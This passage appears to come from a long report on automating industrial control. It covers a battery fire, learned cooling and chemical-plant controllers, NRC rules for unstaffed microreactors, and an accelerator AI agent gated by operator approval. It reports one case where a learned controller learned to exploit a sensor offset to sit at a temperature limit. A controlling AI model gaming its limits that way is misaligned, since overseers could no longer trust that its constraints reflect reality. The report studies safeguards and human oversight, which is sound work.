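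The slow data connection and the key lock were separate problems, and solving one of them would not have been enough. If the contractors had waited 24 hours before turning the key, the operators would have had a full set of data until the telemetry shut down. If the telemetry had stayed on after 13 hours, its data would still not have reached the control facility for another 11. Energy Safe Victoria lists several changes that deal with both:

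- Data from a new Megapack now reach the control system within an hour, and staff must verify this before power flows.
- The key-lock procedure now ensures that the telemetry is working.
- The controller that can disconnect a faulty battery stays on when someone turns the key.
- A new alarm detects a loss of electrical insulation in a battery module, and the software takes the module out of service until someone has investigated.
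- Staff test each cooling system under pressure on site, then inspect it for leaks before the unit goes into service.

The rule about data is a simple stage gate. It also addresses the danger during commissioning, which is often wrongly assumed to be lower than in normal service. The Megapack was already charged when its monitoring was least complete.

Energy Safe Victoria believes that, without the delay and the effects of the key lock, people or automatic equipment would probably have contained the original fault. The regulator does not discuss whether more staff on site would have helped. The leak and the short circuit happened inside a closed container, so someone walking past would probably have noticed nothing until there was smoke, which might have been too late to save the unit. A technician with a portable display would not have had the data unless the display was connected directly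 to the Megapack and the telemetry was still on. Extra staff would therefore probably have changed little, although this is mostly an inference from how the fault developed.

The cause is better established, though not certain. Tesla, which had an interest in the result, carried out the tests that reproduced the fault. The regulator also used video, telemetry and its own examination of the scene, and called the leak the "most likely" cause. Specialists from Fisher Engineering and the Energy Safety Response Group later reached the same conclusion, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Investigation confirms cause of fire at Tesla's Victorian Big Battery in Australia* (2022).

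Testing could resume on 29 September 2021, according to pv magazine Australia's *Australia's biggest battery cleared for testing following fire fallout* (2021). Energy Safe Victoria did not object as long as the new measures, which gave better protection against an initial fire, were in place. It let commissioning continue while it waited for Tesla to explain fully why the fire had spread to the second Megapack, and while designers were still working on ways to prevent that.

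## Learning controllers: data-centre cooling and a chemical plant

The controller at Taum Sauk acted on a wrong level reading, but it followed a written rule, so anyone could look up what it would do. A learned controller derives its settings from past data or from practice, so the people who installed it may not know what it will do. Google announced in 2018 that it had let such software control cooling at several data centres, and a learned controller has operated two valves at a chemical plant in Japan since 2022. In both cases, staff carried out the software's recommendations themselves before it took control.

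### How a learned controller chooses

Most industrial controllers use a fixed formula. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller that keeps liquid at a set level compares the measured level with the target and calculates a valve position from the gap's size, duration and rate of change. Advanced process control (APC) adds a mathematical model of the plant and uses it to choose targets for the PID controllers. According to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, PID control works poorly when several disturbances occur at once, and APC works poorly during rapid vaporization or large changes in the raw material. In these cases, experienced operators have to take over by hand.

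Engineers can replace the formula with a prediction learned from data. They train a neural network on records of past settings and their results until it can estimate, say, how much energy a plant will use if the water is one degree colder. The controller then runs thousands of possible settings through the network and picks the one with the best predicted result.

Alternatively, the software can learn by trial and error, which engineers call reinforcement learning. It tries actions, often in a simulator, gets a score for the results and builds a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. People write the scoring rule, so they still decide what counts as a good result.

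Predictive control and reinforcement learning overlap. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller that predicts and searches but also learns from the results of its own actions. They say its core resembles the software that cools Google's data centres. Yet *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts only the Luo controller as reinforcement learning, because no public primary source has established that Google's was more than predictive control. This distinction matters less to an owner than what the software is allowed to set and whether it keeps changing after it takes control.

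### From advice to control at Google

Computers in a data centre turn electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind first used learned software to advise on cooling. They trained neural networks on data from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not take the cooling system outside its limits. Data-centre managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

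The operators suggested the next step. They had learned some useful practices from the software, such as spreading the cooling over more machines, but carrying out its advice took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that Google therefore let the software send the settings itself. The paper does not describe a stage in which the software waited for approval of each command. The software made a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, so approving each one would have left the operators with much of the same work.

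One control cycle in 2018 went like this:

1. The software, which ran in the cloud, received a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Its neural networks predicted the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of settings.
3. It discarded any settings it had low confidence in, and any that would break the safety limits the operators had defined.
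4. From the remaining combinations, it chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use and sent the commands to the data centre.
5. The local control system checked the commands against its own limits and then carried them out.

The local check could stop a bad command even if the cloud software was faulty or an intruder had taken it over. It also left the operators in charge of the boundaries.

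Google provided several ways to return to ordinary control. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and their commands overrode the software's. If the software broke a safety limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. The conventional on-site control rules were ready to take over, and the transfer was gradual to avoid sudden changes to the equipment. Gamble and Gao also list constant communication between the cloud and the data centre as a safeguard, but do not explain what happened when that communication failed. Presumably the local rules took over, much as the James Clerk Maxwell Telescope closes its own roof.

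This fallback was less demanding than those at the telescopes and oil platforms, because the old automation stayed in place and no crew had to travel to the site. Google also kept the software within a narrower range of settings at first, accepting smaller savings. It planned to widen that range "as the technology matures", but did not say what evidence it would need.

### Alternating days in two cooling plants

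Luo and colleagues, of DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, describe their trials in much more detail. They tested their controller for three months at each of two sites, a university and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At both, it ran the chiller plant, which supplies cold water for air conditioning. The learned controller alternated with Trane's rule-based one, usually daily, so the staff switched back to ordinary control many times, as the crews at Ivar Aasen were to do.

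Every five minutes the software read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. For most of the equipment it chose only a target, and ordinary controllers made the adjustments to reach it. The software had to stay within 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the resulting measurements.

Limits on commands are simpler than limits on results. At one site, the software could set the chillers' water temperature only between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C). A fixed check will always block a command of 60°F, but it will allow 50°F even on a hot afternoon when the building needs 42°F. The owner therefore also needs limits on results, and the software can stay within those only if it predicts the results correctly.

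Luo and colleagues used ten networks for these predictions and treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. For an upper limit *u*, the software kept a candidate only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation (a measure of how much they differ) and α is a caution factor, set to 1. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the total is 44.8 and the setting passes. If it is 0.8, the total is 45.3 and the software rejects the setting. This protects against predictions the networks disagree about, but not against a mistake they all share.

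The software normally chose whichever of the settings that passed had the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 per cent of cases it tried a promising but less certain setting to learn from it. An owner should know about these experiments before granting authority, because they make the controller depart from its own best estimate on the live plant.

Enforcing a limit also depends on having an accurate sensor. In one case, the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The software learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor would read 45°F, the highest value allowed. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction, and it is if the main sensor is right. If the main sensor is faulty, the software has learned to keep a wrong reading within the limit. A learned controller using the same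 loose sensors as Taum Sauk could also have overfilled the reservoir there.

### What went wrong in the buildings

The facility managers could easily recognize an unacceptable situation but had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some of their limits conflicted, leaving the learned controller with no permitted action. Others were too strict, which the engineers discovered when the old controller did things the learned one was forbidden to do. Luo and colleagues report that the learned controller kept measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. They had never required a guarantee that it would stay within these limits, and they relaxed some limits during the work.

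The data also had faults. Some sensors were stuck or gave physically impossible values. Some used different units from the limits written for them, and a limit in the wrong units can look reasonable but never block an action.

Early versions of the model ignored the controller's settings. The old controller had made the same choices in the same conditions, so the weather and the building's demand were enough to predict energy use well. These versions scored well on past data but were useless for choosing settings, because they predicted roughly the same result whatever the controller did.

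The engineers found this with tests that changed one setting at a time. For example, they had the model predict energy use at a time when the building needed little cooling, with one chiller running instead of two. Energy use should fall, but the early models predicted no change. The engineers then reduced the number of inputs and trained the model only on data from days when the learned controller was running, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller. The tests became the main basis for deciding whether to install a new model.

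That decision came up often because the software retrained itself every day. The engineers also fixed software faults during the trials. The three-month record therefore covers a series of related controllers, the last of which had run for much less than three months. An owner who wants to count operating hours towards a stage gate has to decide which changes restart the count.

The engineers wrote fixed rules for choosing the number of chillers, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the networks had difficulty predicting that far ahead. They excluded the chillers' starting order from the trial because its effects lasted for weeks.

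The old controller ran the plant by default, and the learned one could take over only after an operator had turned on a switch. Control returned to the old controller automatically if the software broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or could not produce an action. Either company could also end AI control if it was uncomfortable with the recommendations. In all these cases, Trane had to turn the switch on again by hand before the software could resume control.

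### A distillation column at Yokkaichi

The learned controller at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, took over two important valves that operators had adjusted by hand about every 15 minutes. The owner had tried to automate them with conventional methods and failed. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and separates it from similar substances in a distillation column. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level while the plant uses as much waste heat and as little steam as possible, and weather changes disturb both.

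The plant belonged to JSR when the project began in August 2020 and became part of ENEOS Materials in April 2022. Yokogawa supplied the software, a reinforcement-learning method called FKDPP that it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. A 2026 talk by an ENEOS Materials manager, Yoshiro Sakura, gives the clearest account of the stages. It appears in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored. Together with Yokogawa's 2022 report, it gives this sequence:

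1. Engineers built a simulator of the plant, and the software learned a policy there by trial.
2. They checked the policy on past data, including its response to earlier problems, and then on live data. Experienced operators judged its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, it went back for more training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's distributed control system (DCS), the computers that run the ordinary control loops.
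4. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the software moved the two valves directly for 35 days, or 840 hours.

Unlike shadow mode, the six months of advice let the engineers see how the column responded to a series of the software's decisions, because the recommendations that operators accepted reached the real valves. The recommendations they refused remained untested. The companies' published accounts do not give the number refused, though it would help another owner judge whether six months was long enough.

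During direct control, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", according to Sakura. The software had to stay within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and emergency shutdown remained active, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions are met. Operators monitored the column and could stop the software.

Control Global reports that nobody took over manually in the 35 days and that every product met its specification. But the plant's staff say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that several operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They evidently left it running, and the good result suggests that was the right decision, but the lack of takeovers does not mean that the operators had no doubts. An operator who feels a need to ask first does not fully have the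 authority to stop the software, and in a fast-moving fault the telephone call could take too long.

The trial continued after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the controller. By then it had run for about a year, with outside temperatures varying by around 40°C. Yokogawa also claimed that the same control model could stay in use even after changes to the plant during a shutdown. However, its case study describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. Unless these were different shutdowns, the case study weakens the claim that one model coped with a modified plant.

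Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model. He was speaking at Yokogawa's own user conference, but the plant could switch the software off, so continued use is better evidence than a short trial.

Four years of AI control may also have weakened the fallback. One member of staff told Yokogawa that if things went wrong, "we can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". In normal operation, a person adjusted these two valves every 15 minutes. Experienced operators may now be out of practice, and newer ones may never have learned how to do it. ENEOS Materials could maintain the skill with regular periods of manual control, though the published accounts do not mention any.

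### Other plants, and what was in use by 2026

ENEOS Corporation, the parent company, has a separate project at its Kawasaki refinery with the Japanese software company Preferred Networks. The system uses past data, supplemented by simulated data, to predict future sensor values and the valve movements needed. The first trial lasted two days (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant*, 2021). Continuous use on the same unit began in January 2023 (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System*, 2023). A much larger unit that processes crude oil followed in January 2024 (ENEOS, 2024).

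| Kawasaki unit | Operation | Sensors | Main factors monitored | Valves adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butadiene extraction | Two-day trial, announced December 2021 | Not given | 25 | 12 |
| Butadiene extraction | Continuous from January 2023 | 363 | 13 | 9 |
| Crude oil distillation | Continuous from January 2024 | 930 | 24 | 13 |

The Kawasaki software moves more valves than the Yokkaichi controller, so a mistake could affect more of the process. The companies do not explain why the software controlled fewer valves on the butadiene unit in continuous operation than in the trial. They say the system is more stable and efficient than manual operation but give no percentages. Their announcements do not describe how operators can stop it or what limits apply to it, so an owner could learn more about safeguards from Yokkaichi. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence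 (AI)* lists both Kawasaki units as in regular operation.

Yokogawa has also used its method at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers help remove acid gases from natural gas. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that Yokogawa trained the controllers in a simulator, then introduced them to the unit one part at a time and left the plant's interlocks in place. The "AI agents" in the article are these reinforcement-learning controllers, not the language-model agents discussed in a later section.

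The method is now becoming a standard product. In November 2026, Yokogawa announced a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions built in (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). The AI control function runs inside the plant's field controller, and operators follow it on their usual screens, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written summary published without human review. If that is right, the learned controller no longer needs a link to another computer, which removes one way for it to fail. But the same field controller may then run both the learned controller and the check on its commands, so the emergency shutdown needs separate hardware.

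### Savings and their baselines

Every figure below comes from companies that built, sold or used the system, and each has a different baseline.

| System | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Google, advice, 2016 | 40% of cooling energy | Apparently the same data centre with the recommendations turned off |
| Google, direct control, 2017–2018 | 12% at launch, about 30% after nine months | Energy per unit of cooling before AI control |
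| Luo and colleagues, university | About 9% of the chiller plant's energy | Trane's rule-based controller in similar weather and demand |
| Luo and colleagues, mixed-use building | About 13% of the chiller plant's energy | Trane's rule-based controller in similar weather and demand |
| Yokkaichi | 40% of steam and the related CO2 | Steam previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control |
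| Fadhili, preliminary | 10–15% of amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and steam, about 5% of power | Not specified |

The fall from 40 to 30 per cent at Google does not mean that direct control worked worse than advice, because the measures and baselines differ and Google had narrowed the software's permitted range. The 40 per cent applied only to cooling. Evans and Gao reported a 15 per cent reduction in PUE overhead, the energy used by everything except the computers. In a data centre that used 1.2 units of energy for every unit its computers used, that reduction would lower the total to 1.17, a saving of 2.5 per cent.

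Luo and colleagues made the fairest comparison by alternating the controllers, ignoring the first two hours after each change and using only hours with similar weather and demand. Trane had already tuned its own controller, so the software might save more at an average building. But the trials covered only part of the year, and the software saved less in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the machines were near full capacity and it had fewer options. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* therefore treats the work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

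## Nuclear reactors without operators on site: the US rules

At the Yokkaichi chemical plant, operators kept watching the distillation column after software took over its valves. US rules have long required people to watch nuclear power reactors too, however much of the plant runs automatically. Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, written for large reactors, sets the minimum crew in advance and requires a licensed operator to be at the controls, in the on-site control room, whenever the reactor is running.

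Keeping an operator at the control desk is expensive for a microreactor, which produces from a few kilowatts to tens of megawatts. Radiant Industries, a US developer, plans a reactor with an electrical output of 1 megawatt, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). At full output, such a reactor produces one megawatt-hour per hour, so if an operator costs $80 an hour, each megawatt-hour costs $80 more. At a 1,000-megawatt plant, the same operator adds eight cents per megawatt-hour.

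The NRC has responded with two new sets of rules. Part 53 is in force, and Part 57 is a proposal. Under both, the number of operators and their qualifications depend on how much the plant's safety case (the documented argument that it is safe enough) relies on their actions.

### Part 53 and self-reliant plants

The NRC announced the final version of Part 53 in March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. It is the agency's first new licensing framework for reactors since 1989, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Developers can use it or the older rules.

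Part 53 treats a plant as a self-reliant-mitigation facility if its design can deal with accidents without an operator having to act. A plant that needs someone to act in an accident, such as by starting a pump, is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility.

The owner of a self-reliant plant can employ generally licensed reactor operators. A general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, so these operators do not apply to the NRC individually. They still need specified training, examinations and regular practice. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) says that they may work the controls remotely and that the NRC does not expect them to have a significant role in safety.

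Part 53 also lets an owner propose a crew suited to the plant. Hughes Green and colleagues list the factors in the NRC's guidance for reviewers, including how many reactors and sites each person is responsible for and how long staff would take to travel to the reactor. If the accident analysis assumes that someone opens a valve within an hour, the owner needs either a person who can reach the valve in that time or a reliable remote command to open it. If the analysis assumes no such action, travel time matters much less for safety, although the owner still needs mechanics.

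### Which reactors Part 57 would admit

Part 57 would go further for a narrower group of reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the proposal and its reasons on 1 May in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). An executive order from President Trump set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule. On 22 October the NRC finalised a separate rule on using test data from government reactor programmes. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, this was the first major change to the reactor regulations finalised under that order, so Part 57 was still a proposal then. The NRC does not appear to have issued a final version by 24 November.

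To qualify, a reactor would have to keep the radiation dose from an accident to no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) for a member of the public at the most exposed place outside the restricted area, even if nobody takes shelter or leaves. That is about three times what an average American receives from natural sources in a year. The corresponding test in Part 53 allows up to 25 rem over two hours.

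Applicants could calculate the dose in either of two ways. They could assume an extreme release of radioactive material, however unlikely, which the NRC calls a maximum hypothetical accident. Or they could do more analysis and consider only accidents that are credible for the design. The NRC accepts both methods, though it acknowledges that two identical reactors could end up with different site boundaries as a result.

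The reactor could also contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium. Among the designs the NRC compared, large conventional reactors held 71 to 154 tonnes at the start of a fuel cycle, one large molten-salt design held about 43 tonnes, and the rest held 9.3 or less. The limit therefore seems to be based more on the designs now on offer than on any physical threshold. The NRC asks in the proposal whether a different measure would be better, such as how fast the reactor would heat up if no heat could escape.

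### Two classes of operator

Part 57 would divide reactors by whether an operator must act to keep the dose within 1 rem. The table is based on the proposal and the NRC staff's briefing on it, *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026).

| | Operator-independent facility | Operator-dependent facility |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps the dose within 1 rem | The design alone | The design and at least one operator action |
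| Licence | A general licence; the owner sends the NRC a list of names each year | The NRC licenses each person |
| Training | The owner runs it and the NRC inspects it | The NRC approves the programme first |
| Examination | The owner examines, by methods the NRC has approved | The owner may examine, but the NRC decides on each licence |
| Medical examination | None required | Required |

The classification depends on whether an operator needs to act, not on whether an operator's mistake could cause harm. A reactor might be safe if left alone but unsafe after a wrong command. The NRC recognises this elsewhere in the proposal, where one human-factors requirement also applies if a credible operator or maintenance error could push the dose above the limit.

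An applicant who uses a maximum hypothetical accident may cover this danger anyway, if the assumed release is at least as bad as anything an operator could cause. An analysis of credible accidents covers it only if the analyst treats the wrong command as credible.

Operators under the general licence would need displays that let them assess the plant in an emergency, and a way to shut the reactor down immediately. They could also depart from the conditions of the plant's licence if this was necessary to protect the public in an emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives them this power because it cannot predict every situation. The operators who had been examined least closely might therefore have to handle events that nobody had analysed, although the entry conditions are meant to limit how bad those events could be.

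### Remote control and several reactors per operator

Applicants under Part 57 would describe any equipment for remote monitoring, remote operation or autonomous operation in their safety analysis report. The NRC lets them choose the arrangement, including whether to keep a control room at the reactor. It has asked for public comment on remote and autonomous operation, so the final rule may contain more detail.

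The rule could let a single licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*. The owner would have to justify the number of staff with a human-factors analysis. Once the NRC approved the staffing plan, it would become part of the operating licence, and the owner would need a licence amendment to change it. If the plan states how many reactors each person supervises, the owner could not assign anyone another without an amendment. This would help guard against what happened at Sandsli in Norway, where Equinor made its platform operators responsible for a wind farm as well without counting the combined alarms.

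Some instructions to the reactor would come from outside the operating company. In load following, a plant automatically changes its output in response to external signals, for example when a town needs more electricity. Part 50 does not permit this, but Parts 53 and 57 do if automatic equipment or a qualified person can block a demand that would endanger the reactor. For an unstaffed reactor, it would make sense to put that check at the site, as Google did with its cooling commands, so it still works when the link to the operator is down.

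*Proposed Part 57*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), allows for sites with nobody on them. If such a site used fuel with more uranium-235 than conventional reactor fuel, the owner would have to physically inventory the fuel at least every six months instead of every twelve. The NRC plans to rely on targeted inspections at these plants rather than station a full-time inspector there.

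### What the regulator's researchers are asking

Hughes Green and colleagues began their research with an industry workshop in early 2024. Some developers there planned no remote operation, while others planned to monitor nearly autonomous reactors remotely. The researchers then looked at how moving operators off site might affect the operators' work.

Hughes Green and colleagues start with situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. A remote operator can perceive a worn coolant pump only through sensors. To understand the readings, the operator has to know what is normal for that pump, and predicting how long it will last depends heavily on training. They expect awareness at a distance to be different, though not necessarily worse, and want designers and reviewers to take that into account.

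Workload may be a greater problem when one person supervises several sites. Studies of remote air traffic control and shipping found that people responsible for more than one location at a time had significant difficulties. Conventional nuclear plants also have training, fatigue and procedure programmes that improved over decades, often because something had gone wrong. Remote crews may not be able to rely on these programmes as much.

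An operator with several reactors can also confuse one with another. With six identical reactors on identical screens, the operator might see an alarm from the fourth and send the command to the fifth. But if every screen were different, the operator would have to remember six layouts. Hughes Green and colleagues want the displays to make the important differences between units clear. A designer could keep the layout the same, show each unit's name and location prominently, and have the operator confirm the unit before sending an important command.

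If a reactor has both a remote and a local control room, the crews also have to establish who has control during a transfer. They could misunderstand each other if they do this by telephone. A reactor owner could use a lock like the Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope's, which gives only one room full control, and still require the crews to discuss the plant's condition before transferring control.

In 2021 the NRC drew up ground rules for judging whether remote operation of nuclear plants was feasible. Under the sixth, data and voice links are crucial and designers should consider them early. Hughes Green and colleagues add that the links may need backups, early testing and protection against intruders. Voice links matter because a remote operator may have to talk someone through using a shutdown panel beside the reactor.

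If the safety case depends on a remote operator's action, a broken communications link can prevent that action. When Hughes Green and colleagues wrote in 2025, NRC staff had not decided whether to let a safety analysis rely on remote actions. A cautious approach would be to allow this only if the link meets the same standards as the plant's other safety equipment.

The researchers also expect the NRC to do a smaller human-factors review if a plant's safety does not depend on human action. This saves effort on matters that cannot harm the public. But an operator responsible for ten such reactors could still have too much to do and make mistakes that damage equipment or cut off a customer's electricity.

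### The argument from passive safety

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. At first, this heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of what the reactor produced at full power. A large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power therefore still produces about 200 megawatts just after shutdown, which pumps have to remove. A 3-megawatt reactor still produces about 200 kilowatts, which may escape without pumps if the design provides a good path for it.

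The case for leaving such a reactor without operators goes like this:

1. If the core gets too hot, its physical properties make the power fall.
2. Automatic devices shut the reactor down and keep it shut down.
3. The remaining heat flows out through solid material or is carried away by natural circulation, with no pump and no outside power.
4. The fuel stays cool enough to retain most of its radioactive material.
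5. The dose outside stays below 1 rem even if nobody does anything.

If every step holds, it makes little difference to the public whether the nearest operator is ten metres or a thousand kilometres away. A spillway at Taum Sauk would similarly have let the water out whatever the operators' screens showed. Protection that doesn't depend on operators is a better basis for remote operation than a promise that the link will never fail.

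The argument assumes that the reactor is still in the condition its designers intended. Debris might block an air duct that carries heat away, and at an unstaffed site nobody would be there to notice. Some passive parts cannot be inspected once the reactor has left the factory. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of a link designed to melt at a certain temperature and trigger a safety device. If a worker installs it wrongly, the fault could stay hidden until the link is needed. The NRC therefore requires controls during assembly, including drug and alcohol testing for the workers. An owner also needs regular inspections of the parts that remain accessible.

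### Security, emergencies and shared faults

An unstaffed site has nobody to notice an intruder, and a remotely controlled one can receive false commands. The NRC would require applicants to consider security while designing the reactor, so that the design itself makes an attack difficult where possible. They would also need a cybersecurity programme proportionate to the possible consequences. Scaling the programme this way is reasonable if the estimate of those consequences includes deliberate damage. The passive-safety argument covers accidental equipment failures, but an attacker could block the cooling path and disable the shutdown devices at the same time.

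The NRC would not define emergency planning zones around Part 57 reactors, and it would allow sites in populated areas. It considers precautionary evacuations unnecessary because doses would be low. Owners would still need an emergency plan coordinated with local responders. However, the 1 rem limit applies to the public outside the restricted area. Firefighters who enter an unstaffed site need someone to tell them which parts are dangerous. After the gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley, responders' work was much harder because the company was slow to provide information.

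High-volume licensing depends on building many copies of one design, so a single mistake could affect all of them. Part 57 would let the NRC treat questions it had settled for one reactor as settled for later copies. The agency would review the complete design the first time, and owners would have to run a programme for learning from operating experience. A standard design also makes corrections easier to apply everywhere. But a fault in shared software might shut down ten reactors at once and leave their only operator with ten sets of alarms. Passive safety would still protect the public from radiation, but losing heat in winter would be an emergency for a remote community that relied on one of those reactors.

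The lack of operating experience makes all these judgements less certain. Applicants could show that a design has the required safety features by analysis, tests, a prototype, operating experience or a combination of these. They could start building a reactor before receiving its construction permit only if an earlier reactor of the same design were already operating. The NRC's explanation gives no minimum operating period, so the earlier reactor might have run for only a short time. The proposed operator rules also do not require a reactor to run first with operators on site, as the Ivar Aasen platform did for two years.

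The NRC has faced related criticism over its rule on data from government reactors. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, critics including the Union of Concerned Scientists worried about independent oversight, classified data and lower safety standards. The NRC replied that it would still conduct independent reviews and that applicants must meet all existing requirements, and it added a subsection to the rule to clarify the second point.

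That reply depends on the NRC having enough experienced reviewers. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". The NRC's independent safety committee may also do less. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports a rule that would focus the committee on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. Remote operation should qualify as novel, but the NRC says the committee's reviews do not cover physical security or off-site emergency response, two of the areas where an unstaffed reactor differs most from a conventional one.

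### What has been operated remotely

Hughes Green and colleagues do not name any reactor that has been operated from outside its site boundary. They write that real-world nuclear examples may be limited and that the NRC will need lessons from other industries. One of their examples is offshore oil and gas, where staff on land shut down equipment, adjust settings and acknowledge alarms.

The microreactors that might use the new rules are still at an early stage. In August 2026 the US Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and operate microreactors at military bases, according to ExecutiveGov. As of 23 November, Radiant, which may supply three of them to Fort Benning, was still waiting for an NRC licence to receive and prepare fuel at its planned factory in Tennessee. It would need separate licences to fuel the reactors and test them there, The Vanguard USA reports.

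## AI agents in control rooms: what they may do now

At some particle accelerators, AI agents already send commands to the machine, within limits that staff set. Power companies are more cautious and use agents to read data or prepare studies. Microreactor developers are still waiting for rules that would let them run a site with no operators present.

The learned controllers at Google and Yokkaichi adjusted a fixed list of settings for a fixed purpose, but an AI agent can act on requests that nobody programmed in advance. The agent's language model only produces text. A program called a harness looks in that text for requests to use a tool, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. A tool might look up last night's temperatures or move a magnet, so what the agent can do to a facility depends on which tools the owner connects and what each one is allowed to change.

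Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, an article on agents in grid operation, makes a similar point. Companies use the word "agent" for very different systems, so it is more useful to know whether a system can only read data or can also change it. These cases from 2025 and 2026 show the range:

| What the agent may do | Where | What a mistake could do directly |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | A control-room assistant on trial with German grid operators | Mislead an operator |
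| Prepare work for a decision | Grid-connection studies at Duke Energy, a US power company | Put an error into a study that engineers use |
| Act after approval | Experiments at the Advanced Light Source, an accelerator in California | Interrupt the beam for dozens of experiments |
| Act alone within an approved plan | Sample measurements in an automated laboratory | Waste samples and instrument time |

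The agent with the most freedom has one of the least dangerous jobs.

### One request at the Advanced Light Source

The Advanced Light Source, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, keeps electrons circulating in a ring, where they give off X-rays and ultraviolet light for more than 40 experimental stations. Any interruption of the beam means losing at least half an hour and sometimes several hours. The control system has more than 230,000 channels, each holding a reading or a setting, and operators often need a specialist to tell them which channels matter for a particular problem.

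Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) describe the Accelerator Assistant, an agent they built for this control room, in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*. Their main example concerns the ring's insertion devices, rows of magnets that make the passing electrons emit X-rays. Operators can change the gap between the magnets, which also affects the beam. A user asked the agent to find the smallest and largest gaps of the past three days, then move each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back while measuring the height of the beam. The resulting graph would show whether the beam's height depended on whether the gap was opening or closing, an effect called hysteresis.

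The agent handled the request like this:

1. A language model rewrote the request as a short task description. The software then checked each available tool for relevance and passed only the useful ones to the planner.
2. The planner wrote out the whole procedure before using any tool, including what each step needed and what it would produce.
3. A small, fast model turned "the last three days" into dates. A search tool found the right channels in a database of about 10,000 important ones.
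4. The agent fetched the old gap readings from the archive and wrote a program to find the smallest and largest values. This step only read data.
5. The agent wrote a second program to move the magnets. It first set out what the program should do, then what results it should return, and finally the code. Other software checked the code without running it.
6. The second program would send commands to the accelerator, so an operator had to approve it.
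7. The approved program sent the gap settings through the accelerator's ordinary control system. At each of 30 points it waited five seconds, then measured the beam five times in about a second.
8. A third program drew the graphs, which showed no significant hysteresis.

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the software framework underneath the assistant and explains the approval step in more detail. The software pauses before anything changes and displays the proposed plan or code, which the operator can approve, edit or reject. It also saves its progress, so an operator can approve a plan later, but by then the accelerator's condition may no longer match what the plan assumed.

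### What the operator approved

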